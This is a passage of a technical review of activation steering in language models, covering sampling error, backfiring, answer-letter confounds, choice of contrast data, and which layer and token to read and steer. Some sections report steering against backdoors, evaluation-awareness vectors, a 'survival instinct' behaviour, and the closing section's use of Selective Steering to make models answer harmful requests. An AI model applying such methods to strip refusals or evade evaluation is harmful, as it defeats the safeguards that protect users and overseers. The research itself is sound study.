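With 50 texts per class, two directions for the same concept would have a measured cosine of 0.38. A researcher who measured a cosine of 0.35 between a direction for honesty and one for truthfulness would have no evidence that the model distinguishes the two concepts.

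Using the same texts to estimate two directions has the opposite effect and makes them look more similar. Suppose two unrelated concepts have perpendicular directions, and a researcher estimates both by subtracting the average activation over the same 50 neutral texts. The error in that average enters both estimates, so their cosine is about 0.31 instead of 0. The ceiling therefore applies only to directions extracted from separate texts, and a moderate similarity between directions with a common baseline may be an artefact.

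Published datasets can be much less noisy than this example. In *Understanding (Un)reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) took mean differences from questions whose two answers differ by a single token. Vectors computed from 5 to 30 questions varied widely, but those from 200 to 500 agreed with one another at more than 0.99. Each dataset had only 1,000 questions, so the larger samples probably overlapped, which would raise the agreement somewhat.

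### Backfiring and the choice of prompt

A steering vector with almost no sampling error can still fail on many inputs. In *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (2024), Tan, Chanin and colleagues tested mean-difference vectors on multiple-choice questions. The effect varied greatly from one input to another, and for some inputs steering made the desired answer less likely. Some behaviours could hardly be steered at all, and a vector could fail when the prompt changed.

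Braun and colleagues tested how much steering results depend on the prompts used for extraction. They steered Llama-2-7B-chat at layer 13 for 36 behaviours, with 250 questions per behaviour for extraction and 500 for testing. The extraction prompts varied in whether they ended with the answer, began with an instruction to show or avoid the behaviour, and included five worked examples. Leaving out all three would make the positive and negative texts identical, so there were seven usable combinations.

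The format of the prompt changes the direction. Vectors extracted from the same questions but with different prompt types had cosine similarities between 0.07 and 0.86. Sampling error can't explain these differences, because vectors from the same prompt type agree almost perfectly at that sample size.

It made little difference to the steering, though. All seven types raised the score of the desired answer on average, and none was clearly best. With every type, the vector lowered that score on about a third of the test questions. The share depended mostly on the behaviour and ranged from 3 to 50 percent. It includes any drop, however small, so the model didn't necessarily change its answer on those questions.

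Azizi, Fayyazi and colleagues (2026), in *The Sharp Directions Are Against You*, offer an explanation for backfiring based on curvature. To second order, adding a small vector v changes a loss that measures the undesired behaviour by

g·v + ½vᵀHv

where g is the gradient of the loss and H is the matrix of its second derivatives. Changing the sign of v reverses the first term but not the second. Along a direction with strong positive curvature, the second term can dominate, and the loss then rises whichever way one pushes. In 36 test conditions on three models, steering along such sharp directions reversed the intended effect on 53 to 100 percent of inputs. This suggests that noise in a steering vector could do more harm than dilute it, if part of the noise lies along sharp directions.

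### Predicting success from the contrast data

Since reliability depends on the dataset, Braun and colleagues looked for properties of the extraction activations that predict it. They found that two measures do:

- Directional agreement is the average cosine similarity between the difference for each pair and the overall mean difference.
- Discriminability, d′, measures how well the positive and negative activations separate along the mean difference.

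Behaviours with high values on either measure had larger steering effects and fewer reversals. For the behaviours easiest to steer, the two sets of activations formed tight, separate clusters. For the hardest ones, they overlapped heavily, and some pairs differed in directions nearly perpendicular to the steering vector.

Directional agreement is closely related to sampling error. Let δ be the average of the pair differences d, and let R be their variance divided by the squared length of δ, tr(Cov(d))/‖δ‖². The cosine between a single pair's difference and δ is about 1/√(1 + R), and the cosine between two vectors computed from separate sets of n pairs is about 1/(1 + R/n). A cosine of 0.99 between vectors from 250 pairs each corresponds to an R of about 2.5. With that R, a single pair's difference would have a cosine of 0.53 with the average, and two vectors from five pairs each would have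 a cosine of 0.67 with each other. So behaviours that are hard to steer should also need more pairs before the vector's direction becomes stable.

More contrast pairs won't necessarily make a behaviour steerable. Braun (2025) concludes in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* that steering is unreliable when no single direction approximates the model's representation of the behaviour well. If each pair differs in its own direction, a very precise estimate of the average difference can still suit few inputs.

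*Sweep Less, Steer More* (2026) uses the separation measure d′ to try to reduce the search for good steering settings. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) finds that, in artificial data with known features, measures of separation closely track how well the recovered direction matches the true one.

However, these measures show only whether the pairs differ consistently, not how they differ. If every positive text ended in "A" and every negative one in "B", agreement and separation could be nearly perfect for a vector that represented only the letter.

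### Letters instead of meanings

Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026) tested for this problem in *What Does Activation Steering Control?* using NormBank, a dataset that labels behaviours as taboo, normal or expected depending on the situation. Each contrastive pair described the same behaviour in the same setting, but with different circumstances that changed the label. The prompt listed the options as A for taboo, B for normal and C for expected, and the researchers read the activations just before the model would answer. They then computed the mean difference in activations for each pair of labels, such as from taboo to expected.

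They then kept the vectors fixed and changed only the letters in the test questions. If A now means "expected", a vector towards "expected" should make the model more likely to answer A, whereas a vector that only represents the letter C will still make it more likely to answer C.

The table gives the average effect on four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. It shows the change in the log-probability of the target option minus that of the opposite option, after subtracting the effect of random vectors of equal length.

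| Meanings of A, B and C in the test | Effect on the original letters | Effect on the intended meanings |
|---|---|---|
| Taboo, normal, expected (as in extraction) | 4.63 | 4.63 |
| Expected, taboo, normal | 3.00 | −0.33 |
| Normal, expected, taboo | 3.07 | −0.97 |
| Normal, taboo, expected | 3.56 | 0.56 |
| Taboo, expected, normal | 4.13 | 2.18 |
| Expected, normal, taboo | 3.19 | 0.02 |

Steering looks very successful with the original letters, where a log-odds change of 4.63 multiplies the odds by about a hundred. When new letters are used, most of the effect is still on the old letters, and steering makes the intended meaning less likely on two of the five mappings.

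The vectors seem to contain some meaning. Suppose a vector acted only on letters, raising its target letter, lowering the opposite letter by the same amount and leaving the third alone. Its effect on meanings, averaged over the three contrasts, would be zero in the last three rows, where two labels trade places, and about −1.5 in the two rows where every label moves. All five observed values are higher than these, though one only barely.

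Gao and colleagues then tested whether the effect depended on the letter or its place on the page by shuffling the rows and replacing A, B and C with X, Y and Z or with 1, 2 and 3. In every model, the effect depended more on the label's place in the alphabet or number sequence than on its row, so a vector that had steered the model towards C also steered it towards Z and 3, although less strongly. In this wider test, the effect depended more on meaning than on the letter in Qwen2.5-7B, but on the letter in the other three models.

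To find which part of the steering vector produced the letter effect, they computed the gradients of the differences between the letters' scores. These gradients show how to change an activation to favour one letter over another. Sixteen or fewer directions captured most of these gradients. The part of the steering vector in the span of these directions had 15.4 percent of the vector's squared length but produced 96.3 percent of the letter effect. The rest of the vector produced 1 percent.

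This result also means that two steering vectors can have a low cosine and still have similar effects. A component with 15.4 percent of a vector's squared length has a cosine of only 0.39 with the whole vector. Two vectors that shared only this component would have a cosine of 0.15 and nearly the same effect on the letters. Something similar could explain why Braun and colleagues obtained very different but equally effective vectors from different prompt types.

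When Gao and colleagues read the activations at the end of the scenario, before the options appeared, the letter effect fell from 0.218 to 0.004 on a probability scale. The effect was also much weaker halfway through the network than at three-quarters of the depth, where they ran the main tests. Plausibly, the model has computed its answer by the later layers and is preparing to output a particular letter, so the pairs differ in that letter as well as in the judgement behind it.

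The problem doesn't always occur. On a test of whether one sentence implies another, vectors from three models again followed the letters, but Qwen's followed the meanings. On Social Chemistry 101, a dataset of actions labelled bad, ok or good, the vectors followed meaning under all five new mappings. For that dataset, however, Gao and colleagues used middle layers, where letters had little influence on the NormBank results either. The choice of layer may therefore explain the difference as well as the data does.

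A researcher can avoid the bias by varying the letters during extraction. If each label appears equally often with each letter, the letters' effects should largely cancel in the mean difference.

Multiple-choice scores can also mislead for reasons unrelated to the answer letters. Gao and colleagues tested Panickssery and colleagues' published vectors on two Llama 2 models. The refusal vector greatly raised the multiple-choice score but didn't increase refusal in open-ended answers. The sycophancy vector increased sycophancy only in open-ended answers, as Panickssery and colleagues had also found. Only the hallucination vector had the intended effect in both formats.

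### Shared speakers in a speech model

Using texts by the same authors, or from the same templates, can make directions for different concepts look alike. In *Steering Follows Geometry, Not Labels*, Kuli (2026) measured this kind of effect in Moshi, a speech model that listens and talks at the same time. Kuli computed directions for anger, happiness, sadness and surprise by subtracting the average activation for neutral recordings from the average for each emotion. There were 800 clips per emotion, but only ten speakers.

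Kuli split the data by speaker, computing each emotion's direction once from five speakers and once from the other five. The two directions for anger had a cosine of 0.65, barely higher than the 0.60 between anger and surprise. The two for happiness had a cosine of 0.60, compared with 0.59 between happiness and surprise. But the cosine between the two sadness directions was 0.58 higher than the cosine between sadness and the closest other emotion.

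The cosines between emotion directions were about a third lower when the directions came from different speakers than when they all came from the same ten. Subtracting neutral recordings by the same people should mostly cancel the fixed features of a voice, so the extra similarity from shared speakers may reflect habits such as raising one's voice for every emotion.

Splitting the clips at random would have hidden this, because both halves would have contained the same ten voices. For k speakers and n clips, the squared error of an average is roughly

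B/k + W/n

where B is the variance between speakers and W is the variance between clips by the same speaker. With hundreds of clips the second term is tiny, but only more speakers can reduce the first. The same goes for a thousand texts generated from ten templates, which may be little better than ten texts.

The measured cosine between the anger and surprise directions is 0.60. Separate estimates of the same direction have a cosine of at most about 0.65 for either emotion, so the ceiling formula gives a corrected value above 0.9. In these data, the two directions appear almost the same.

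The steering results fit this. Kuli scored the generated speech with an emotion classifier. For speech steered with the anger vector, the classifier gave an average probability of 0.18 to anger and 0.33 to happiness. For the surprise vector, it gave 0.14 to surprise and 0.46 to happiness. Speech steered with the sadness vector scored 0.65 for sadness, higher than real sad recordings.

Part of the failure comes from the model. When Moshi merely re-rendered real angry recordings, their anger score fell by more than half. The direction also matters. When Kuli removed half of the component that the emotion directions share, the anger vector's score for anger rose from 0.18 to 0.29 and its score for happiness fell from 0.33 to 0.16. Removing the whole component left a vector that produced almost no anger.

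Comparing an emotion with neutral speech gives a direction for whatever distinguishes the two, much of which is shared by several emotions. Comparing anger with happiness would cancel the shared part. But removing that part entirely made steering for anger fail, so neither comparison is fully correct.

### Instructions, personality descriptions and the model's own choices

Researchers also have to decide what counts as an example of the concept. Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, compared nine ways of obtaining a direction for risk-taking, which fall into four families. Six of the nine used the same estimator, the mean difference at the last token of the prompt, scaled to length one.

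They tested the directions on four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. To measure behaviour, they had the models play two games that psychologists use to measure risk-taking. In one, the player turns over cards for points until they stop or turn over a losing card. In the other, the player pumps up a balloon that may burst. To collect self-reports, they gave the models a general personality questionnaire and one about risky activities.

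The table gives the median difference between adding and subtracting the vector, measured in standard deviations of the same difference for random vectors. The researchers counted an effect as real if it exceeded 3.5 standard deviations.

| Source of the direction | Behaviour | Self-report |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions for the task, such as to flip as many cards as possible | 6.2 | 6.9 (personality), 33.4 (risky activities) |
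| Situations in which the model itself chose more or less risk | 42.1 | 1.8 |
| Descriptions of a person who likes risk | 0.7 | 6.6 |
| Broad personality profiles that don't mention risk | 0.4 | 8.9 |

A vector extracted from descriptions of risk-lovers makes a model describe itself as a risk-lover but doesn't make it gamble. A vector extracted from the model's own choices makes it gamble but hardly changes how it describes itself. Someone who used only one source and one kind of test could have concluded either that steering for risk-taking works very well or that it doesn't work at all.

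Much of the effect that instruction vectors have on behaviour comes from a concept other than risk. In the card game, an instruction to take risks is also an instruction to choose a large number. Kocielnik and colleagues removed 12 directions for such shortcuts, of which the ones for quantity mattered most. The instruction vectors then kept 32 percent of their effect on behaviour, while the vectors from the model's own choices kept 74 percent.

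Those vectors are also narrow in that they kept only 7 percent of their effect when the researchers applied them to the game they hadn't come from. The researchers built them by sorting card boards according to how many cards the model would turn over, and those boards must differ in whatever made the model more or less cautious. The vectors may therefore represent something like "this board looks safe" rather than an appetite for risk.

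The source of the texts affected the direction much more than the model or the layer did. The pairing of families accounted for 60 percent of the variation in cosine similarity between directions, layer depth for 4.5 percent, and the model for 0.6 percent.

### Training data as contrast data

In *Genesis Steering*, Bodin, Aubinais and colleagues (2026) tested whether the best contrast data for refusal are the examples from which the model learned to refuse. Their main model was Tülu-3-8B, whose finetuning data are public. They drew 128 refusals and 128 helpful answers from each of seven safety datasets, three of which had been used to train Tülu, and computed a mean difference for each dataset. As a control, they repeated the tests on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which starts from the same base model but isn't known to have trained on any of the seven.

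Steerability here is the share of prompts on which at least one tested steering strength produces the opposite behaviour, so that the model answers a harmful request or refuses a harmless one. It averages the shares for the two kinds of request with equal weight.

| Dataset | Part of Tülu's training | Tülu | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuardMix | Yes | 0.990 | 0.960 |
| HH-RLHF | No | 0.977 | 0.935 |
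| WildJailbreak | Yes | 0.956 | 0.907 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | No | 0.929 | 0.794 |
| CoCoNot, rows left out of training | No | 0.928 | 0.887 |
| CoCoNot | Yes | 0.924 | 0.867 |
| Do-Not-Answer | No | 0.730 | 0.667 |

On Tülu, the three datasets used in its training scored 0.066 higher on average than the others. The gap was larger on Llama, at 0.090, though Llama isn't known to have been trained on them. Their presence in Tülu's training data therefore doesn't explain the advantage. The CoCoNot rows left out of Tülu's training also worked as well as those included, which supports the same conclusion.

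Much of the gap comes from Do-Not-Answer. Without that dataset, the gap shrinks to 0.012 on Tülu and 0.039 on Llama. The rest of the ranking is nearly the same on both models, with PKU-SafeRLHF the main exception, so some datasets seem to be better sources of a refusal direction than others. But small differences may be sampling error, since vectors from ten random draws of 256 examples from the pooled datasets scored between 0.949 and 0.981 on Tülu. The measure is also lenient, because it counts success at any steering strength.

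Choosing examples non-randomly had a much larger effect. For models with secret training data, Bodin and colleagues tried membership inference, which uses a model's predictions to guess whether it was trained on a given text. On Tülu, the examples that looked most like training data gave slightly better vectors than random ones. On Llama, the top-ranked examples by one such score gave a steerability of 0.489, compared with 0.915 for the lowest-ranked examples and an average of 0.943 for random draws, with the same model, estimator and number of texts. Bodin and colleagues suggest that the selection brought refusals and helpful answers closer together in activation space.

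### Synthetic texts and real outputs

A model's own outputs aren't always better contrast data than invented examples, though they may seem more authentic. *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming* (Takehi, Teoh and colleagues, November 2026) describes how GPT-6 Astra improved a small model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, by editing 0.016 percent of its weights. The small model often got stuck repeating the same reasoning. After the edit, its score on the mathematics test MATH-500 rose from 7.9 to 48.1 percent.

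Two weeks later, Wang, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *A closer look at "Sparks of Weight-Space Programming"*, showed that the edit is equivalent to activation steering. If a layer multiplies its input x by a weight matrix W, then adding the matrix vuᵀ to W changes the output by

v(u·x)

This is a push along a fixed direction v, with a strength that depends on the current input.

Astra found v using generated pairs of short texts, one with repetition and one without, instead of loops from Qwen's real answers. Wang and colleagues found that the synthetic texts gave a substantially more effective direction, probably because the texts in each pair differ in little besides repetition. Real answers that loop probably also differ from those that don't in length and problem difficulty, and these differences would affect the mean difference too.

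Directions extracted from invented examples can also fail to change the intended behaviour. In *Ghost Hunt*, a November 2026 blog post, Harabor, Ye and colleagues tried to switch off backdoors, hidden behaviours that a model shows only when a certain trigger appears in the prompt. They tested 16 models with up to 8 billion parameters. They extracted one direction from six general questions that Anthropic researchers had used to build a probe for detecting backdoored models. Steering with this direction worked no better than steering with a random one.

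With only six questions, sampling error may have contributed, but the questions' content probably matters too. A direction built from the trigger worked better, though a user who suspected a backdoor wouldn't know the trigger and so couldn't write the texts needed to build that direction.

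## Which layer and which token the direction is read from

For a text of 100 tokens, Llama-3.1-8B computes 3,200 activations, one for each token at each of its 32 layers. After choosing the texts and the estimator, a researcher still has to choose which of these activations to compute the direction from. The layers and tokens of the chosen activations are the reading site. The writing site is the layers and tokens where the researcher later adds the direction. Papers often report only one of these two sites.

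The place a direction is read from often differs from the place it is added. In its multiple-choice tests, *Sweep Less, Steer More* reads activations at the answer letter but adds the vector one token earlier, at the opening bracket, where the model predicts the letter.

The meaning of a steering coefficient also depends on which tokens the vector is added to. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* used mean-difference vectors on a Gemma model with coefficients of up to 3 when adding the vector to all tokens, 5 for all prompt tokens, and 50 for the last prompt token alone or the output tokens alone.

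Which layer works can depend on which tokens the vector is added to. *Line of Sight* (2025) adds steering vectors at the image tokens of a model that processes both images and text. The effect was smaller in deeper layers. Setting the activations of all image tokens to zero was catastrophic in early layers but made almost no difference after layer 12, presumably because the model had already moved the information to other tokens.

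### Why the direction changes with depth

Each layer adds something to the residual stream, and what it adds can depend on the concept. If δ_l is the mean difference before layer l, the mean difference after it is

δ_{l+1} = δ_l + (f̄+ − f̄−)

where f̄+ and f̄− are the average vectors that the layer adds to the activations of texts with and without the concept. Suppose that the mean difference for politeness is (2, 0) and that the next layer adds (0, 2) more to polite texts than to impolite ones. The mean difference is then (2, 2), at 45° to the old one, though the texts and the estimator are the same.

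Late layers also help predict the next token, so directions from them can partly represent a particular word or, as in Gao and colleagues' tests, an answer letter.

Directions extracted at some layers can rank new texts in reverse. *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* (Singh and Chaudhary, 2026) reports results for mean-difference vectors for evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that someone is testing it. Each vector was used to distinguish test prompts from realistic ones in another dataset. For Phi-3 Medium, the vector from layer 39 had an AUROC of 0.73. The vector from layer 24 had an AUROC of 0.22, below the 0.5 expected from guessing, so it usually scored realistic prompts higher than test prompts.

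*Selective Steering* (Dang and Ngo, 2026) also shows that activations in Qwen2.5-7B grow rapidly in length in the early layers and again near the output. A vector of fixed length therefore shifts activations relatively less in the last layers, and comparisons between layers have to account for this.

### The most readable layer and the most steerable layer

Many researchers choose the layer where a probe detects the concept most accurately. High probe accuracy shows that the information is present, but not that later layers will use a change to it, which steering requires. At the last layer, for example, the information may be very clear, but there are no later layers to use it.

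Wang, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best*, tested this assumption with emotions in three models that process text, sound and images. They extracted a separate vector at each layer and scaled it to 12 percent of the length of the activation it was added to. A text classifier then measured how much the target emotion increased in the model's writing. These were the best layers, counting from 0:

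| Model | Number of layers | Best layer for the probe | Best layer for steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 28 | 27 | 20 |
| Phi-4-Multimodal | 32 | 25 | 15 |
| MiniCPM-o-4.5 | 36 | 10 | 19 |

On Qwen, adding the joy vector at layer 27 raised the average probability of joy by 0.02, the same increase as from a random vector. Adding joy vectors at layers 10, 14, 18 and 22 together raised it by 0.55. The 26-fold gap that Wang and colleagues report therefore compares four layers with one. Adding the vector at layer 18 alone raised the probability by 0.15, about seven times the effect at layer 27.

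Wang and colleagues suggest that the model's choice of words becomes fixed between these layers. When they multiplied Qwen's activations by its output matrix, the word for the target emotion typically first entered the top 50 candidates at layer 23. On this account, a vector added after that point would come too late to change the choice. They also proposed a formula in which steering at a layer depends on how far probe accuracy exceeds a threshold and on how many layers remain. The formula predicted the best layer exactly for Qwen and to within one layer for Phi-4, but it missed by nine layers for MiniCPM. Even the Qwen and Phi-4 results are weak evidence for the formula, because Wang and colleagues fitted two parameters to each model to predict a single number.

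The Qwen result is the strongest of the three, but Wang and colleagues trained those probes on speech or images and tested them on text, so an ordinary text probe might do best at a different layer. MiniCPM's best steering layer may mostly reflect noise, since adding joy vectors at four layers had no clear effect on that model. This weakens the paper's claim that the best steering layers of all models lie between about half and three-quarters of the depth.

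Later layers can also cancel the change that steering makes. *Stories in Space* (2026) reports steering with probe weights at layer 9, where the probes for all the domains studied were close to their most accurate. Steering at a single layer didn't change the model's behaviour. Measurements in later layers showed that the activations had changed as intended, but the change disappeared within a few layers. Steering at a range of layers made it last until the output. Someone who had tried only the single layer might have concluded that the direction was wrong.

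### Last prompt token, answer letter or average

With chat models, researchers often read the direction from one of the last tokens of the prompt. These tokens usually belong to the chat template, the fixed text that marks where the user's message ends and the model's reply begins. *Efficient and accurate steering of Large Language Models through attention-guided feature learning* compares four neighbouring template tokens in Llama-3.1-8B on 512 concepts. Half the prompts began with an instruction, such as to play someone who is afraid of marriage, and all ended in the same four tokens. The table gives the percentage of concepts the researchers could steer.

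| Type of concept | Header-opening marker | The word "assistant" | Header-closing marker | Newline | Chosen by attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fears | 75 | 9 | 10 | 12 | 73 |
| Love of a place | 77 | 7 | 20 | 23 | 78 |
| Personas | 46 | 25 | 63 | 33 | 63 |
| Experts | 36 | 14 | 55 | 34 | 79 |
| Moods | 73 | 79 | 99 | 97 | 99 |
| Average | 61 | 27 | 49 | 40 | 78 |

The marker that closes the header is the best single token for extracting mood directions and one of the worst for fear directions. Researchers who tested only moods would have recommended it, and anyone who then used it for fears would have concluded that fears are almost impossible to steer. The pattern was similar with the mean difference, PCA and regression.

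The last column comes from a rule that selects, at each layer, the token with the highest attention to the instruction, on the assumption that its activation contains the most information about the concept. Testing every combination would be infeasible, because choosing one of four tokens at each of 32 layers gives 4³² possibilities.

A token position that works well for extraction in one model may not exist in another. *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) points out that chat templates add different numbers of tokens, which can change the best position.

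If the contrastive pairs contain complete responses, there are more options. *Sweep Less, Steer More* compares three on Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3.5-9B, for five behaviours including sycophancy and hallucination. One reads the last prompt token, with a system prompt that asks for the behaviour or its opposite. The others use the resulting responses without the system prompt, and read either the last token or the average over all tokens. A language model graded the steered answers, on a scale converted to run from 0 to 1. Averaged over the 15 combinations of model and behaviour, the scores were:

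| Reading site | Unsteered | Layer with the highest d′ | Best of the three layers with the highest d′ | Best layer in a full sweep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average over the response | 0.35 | 0.81 | 0.85 | 0.89 |
| Last prompt token | 0.35 | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.95 |
| Last response token | 0.35 | 0.54 | 0.61 | 0.71 |

The last response token was clearly the worst. *Language Steering for Multilingual In-Context Learning* (2026) likewise reports that averaging over tokens works better than reading the last one when steering between languages, and attributes this to the last token's sensitivity to position and punctuation. The last token of a response is often a full stop, whereas the last token of a prompt comes just before the model begins its answer.

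With the best layer, directions read from the last prompt token scored slightly higher than directions averaged over the response. Most of the difference came from survival instinct, for which the last prompt token scored 0.99 on Qwen and the average scored 0.45. A response about being switched off contains many words that have little to do with wanting to survive, which may dilute the average.

Reading the direction at the answer letter removes the need to decide how to summarise a response, but a vector read there may not affect free-form text, as tests of the published refusal vector showed.

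### Reading a padding token by mistake

Code for extracting activations often counts tokens from the end of the text. Singh and Chaudhary used 204 two-option questions about whether the model knew it was being tested, each with an answer such as "(A)" attached. They found that fixed positions often captured the end-of-sequence token or padding, the filler that makes all texts in a batch equally long. They therefore located the answer's closing bracket in each model's tokens. It was third from the end in the Gemma 3 models and Llama-3 8B, and second from the end in the two Phi-3 models.

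The output doesn't show that a direction was read from the wrong token, because a padding token's activation has the usual length and the subtraction still gives a vector. If the code reads the last position in a padded batch, it gets a real token from the longest text and padding from the shorter ones, so the mean difference can partly represent text length. An end-of-sequence token may contain some information about the answer, in which case the vector might work a little and look like a weak steering direction. Printing the token at the chosen position for a few texts would expose the mistake.

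Even with the right token, steering alone changed the model's judgement on only 15.5 to 41 percent of prompts, and it was least effective on the small Gemma models. Singh and Chaudhary suggest that small models represent evaluation awareness less clearly. Another possible explanation is that the four layers they steered, chosen for having the highest AUROC, were poor ones to steer. On Gemma 3 1B, the highest AUROC at any layer was only 0.61.

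### Full sweeps and the d′ shortcut

The most direct way to choose a layer is a full sweep, which extracts a vector at every candidate layer, adds each one at several strengths while the model answers validation questions, and keeps the best combination of layer and strength. The final score comes from a separate set of test questions. In *Sweep Less, Steer More*, a sweep of 22 layers at five strengths required 110 steered runs for each behaviour and model.

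A layer sweep done for one behaviour may not need repeating for others. Tan and colleagues tested every layer of Llama-2-7B-chat and Qwen-1.5-14B-chat and found that the best layer for steering was nearly the same across many datasets. It was also the same for the datasets on which steering worked worst, so a bad choice of layer didn't explain those failures.

*Sweep Less, Steer More* replaces most of the sweep with d′, which Braun and colleagues had used to predict which behaviours are easy to steer. The procedure has three steps:

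1. At each layer, compute the mean difference and project the training activations onto it.
2. Calculate d′ from these projections and rank the layers by it.
3. Run the steered model only at the highest-ranked layer, or at the top three, and tune the strength there.

The first two steps need no extra runs of the model. In the multiple-choice tests, the top layer gave a median of 83 percent of the improvement from a full sweep, with five steered runs instead of 110. The best of the top three layers gave 97 percent with 15 runs. For free-form answers, the medians for the top layer and the best of the top three were 89 and 100 percent with response averages, 80 and 99 percent with the last prompt token, and 33 and 90 percent with the last response token.

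Some failures don't show up in the medians. For hallucination on Llama, multiple-choice accuracy was 0.36 without steering, 0.48 at the top layer, 0.66 at the best of three and 0.80 in the full sweep. The comparison also doesn't include a randomly chosen layer, so it doesn't show how much of the improvement an arbitrary layer from 10 to 31 would have given.

*Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) proposes a different shortcut for choosing the layer: multiply each layer's activations by the output matrix and check whether the concept is already visible in the result. On Gemma-2-2B, steering at the recommended layer was more efficient than steering at the middle layer for all five groups of concepts tested. However, the method requires a single correct token, which behaviours such as sycophancy don't have.

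### TopoSteer and the spread of the differences

Nguyen, Gutiérrez-del-Pozo and colleagues (2026) argue in *TOPOSTEER* that separation between the classes is the wrong measure for choosing layers. At each layer, their method rescales every coordinate to have the same variance and computes the difference vector for each contrastive pair. It then treats these vectors as points and connects them with a minimum spanning tree, the shortest network of straight lines between points that joins them all. The layer's score is the total length of these lines, and the method steers the layers with the highest scores.

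A high score means the differences vary widely from pair to pair. If the variation within each class doubles while the class means and coordinate scaling stay the same, the tree's length doubles and d′ halves. Adding the same vector to every difference doesn't change the tree's length, so the score doesn't directly measure the mean difference, which is the vector used for steering.

Preferring layers where the difference varies from pair to pair is compatible with Braun and colleagues' finding that behaviours with consistent differences are easier to steer, because they compared different behaviours at a single layer rather than different layers for the same behaviour. In early layers, the activation at an answer of "Yes" probably represents little besides that word, so the differences would be very similar. They may vary only once the model has combined the answer with the question.

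Nguyen and colleagues tested the method on two Llama and three Qwen models with 3 to 32 billion parameters. They used about 700 yes-or-no questions for each of six behaviours and added the mean differences with a coefficient of 1. The table shows the average probability of the desired answer across the five models, in percent.

| How the layers were chosen | One layer | Three layers |
|---|---|---|
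| No steering | 75.3 | 75.3 |
| Separation between classes | 76.5 | 77.0 |
| At random | 76.6 | 77.8 |
| LayerNavigator | 77.7 | 78.9 |
| TopoSteer | 78.0 | 79.4 |
| TopoSteer, differences scaled to length one | 79.2 | 82.2 |

LayerNavigator, an earlier method, adds a measure of consistency to the measure of separation. TopoSteer's ten reported wins over LayerNavigator in 15 comparisons come from the version that scales every difference to length one. The original version won seven, lost seven and tied one. Most of the scaled version's lead comes from Qwen2.5-3B. Scaling also discards how far the pairs move, the information that the paper presents as the reason for the method.

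Choosing layers by separation did no better than choosing them at random, which seems to contradict *Sweep Less, Steer More*. For two classes of equal size, the measure of separation equals d′²/(d′² + 4), so it would rank layers exactly as d′ does if both used the same scaling of coordinates. The disagreement may come from the steering strength, which *Sweep Less, Steer More* tunes at each layer over values from 1 to 10, while Nguyen and colleagues kept it at 1. On Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-32B, no method improved the average by as much as one point with a single layer.

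TopoSteer chooses layers without any steered runs. Nguyen and colleagues compared it with W2S-Multi, which learns to choose layers for each input from tests of how well the candidates steer. Averaged over one, two and three layers, TopoSteer scored 78.9 percent in 8.4 minutes and W2S-Multi scored 81.3 percent in 15.9 minutes. TopoSteer's improvement was about 60 percent of W2S-Multi's. They didn't compare TopoSteer with a full sweep, which would take a lot of computation for several layers at once, because there are 4,960 ways to choose three layers out of 32.

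On Qwen2.5-3B, whether steering worked at all sometimes depended on the choice of layers. For conscientiousness, LayerNavigator selected layers 21 to 23, and steering there gave the desired answer a probability of 52 percent. The scaled version of TopoSteer selected the last three layers, 33 to 35, and the probability was 85 percent. Wang and colleagues found almost no effect at the end of the network, but they measured the emotion of a whole text instead of a yes-or-no answer. The best layer may depend on whether the goal is to change the emotion of a text or a yes-or-no answer.

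### The answer-polarity axis

The way researchers write contrastive pairs can distort a layer score without affecting the steering vector. In Nguyen and colleagues' data, both texts in a pair contain the same question, one followed by "Yes" and the other by "No". For half the questions, "Yes" is the answer that shows the behaviour, and for the other half it is "No". The difference vector for a pair is therefore

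d = b + t or d = b − t

where b comes from the behaviour and t from the words "Yes" and "No". The sign depends only on how someone phrased the question. Nguyen and colleagues call the direction of t the answer-polarity axis.

The two kinds of question are equally common, so t cancels in the mean difference, but the individual differences still form two clusters. Suppose the behaviour's contribution, b, is (2, 0) in every pair and t is (0, 3). Half the differences are then b + t = (2, 3) and the other half are b − t = (2, −3). Their average is (2, 0), which is exactly b. But each difference has a cosine similarity of only 0.55 with that average, so this layer would score poorly on a measure of consistency even though the behaviour contributes the same amount to every pair.

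The axis can also distort d′. If t is perpendicular to the mean difference, d′ doesn't change. If t partly overlaps with the mean difference, variation between "Yes" and "No" widens each class's spread along the steering direction. Removing the axis then improves separation only if it removes a fraction of the within-class variance greater than the squared cosine between the axis and the mean difference.

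TopoSteer's score is less sensitive to the clusters because a tree that connects 700 points has 699 lines, and only one of them has to cross the gap between the clusters. For one behaviour, alliance building, removing the axis left TopoSteer's five highest-ranked layers unchanged. But the axis doesn't explain why TopoSteer and LayerNavigator choose different layers, since removing it brought LayerNavigator's ranking closer to TopoSteer's on only one of the six tasks.

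The letters A and B can cause the same problem. Balancing them removes their effect from the mean difference, but not from the scores researchers use to choose a layer.

### Selective Steering

Dang and Ngo choose layers by a simpler rule. They compute the mean difference at every layer and keep the one with the highest average cosine similarity to the others. They then project the two class means at each layer onto this single direction and use it to steer only the layers where the two projections have opposite signs.

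The rule depends on whether the two projections have opposite signs. It would select a layer with projections of −1 and 1 but not one with projections of 5 and 9, even though the second gap is twice as large. This makes some sense for the paper's method, which rotates activations around the origin instead of adding a vector.

They tested the full method on eight Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with 1 to 9 billion parameters, using it to make the models answer harmful requests. Extracting activations and choosing the layers took about two minutes for a typical model. On three of the models, they also compared their rule with other choices of layers. The table gives the percentage of 104 harmful requests that the model answered.

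| Layers steered | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Qwen2.5-3B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random half | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| First half | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Second half | 4 | 0 | 24 |
| All | 31 | 55 | 28 |
| Opposite signs | 74 | 85 | 68 |

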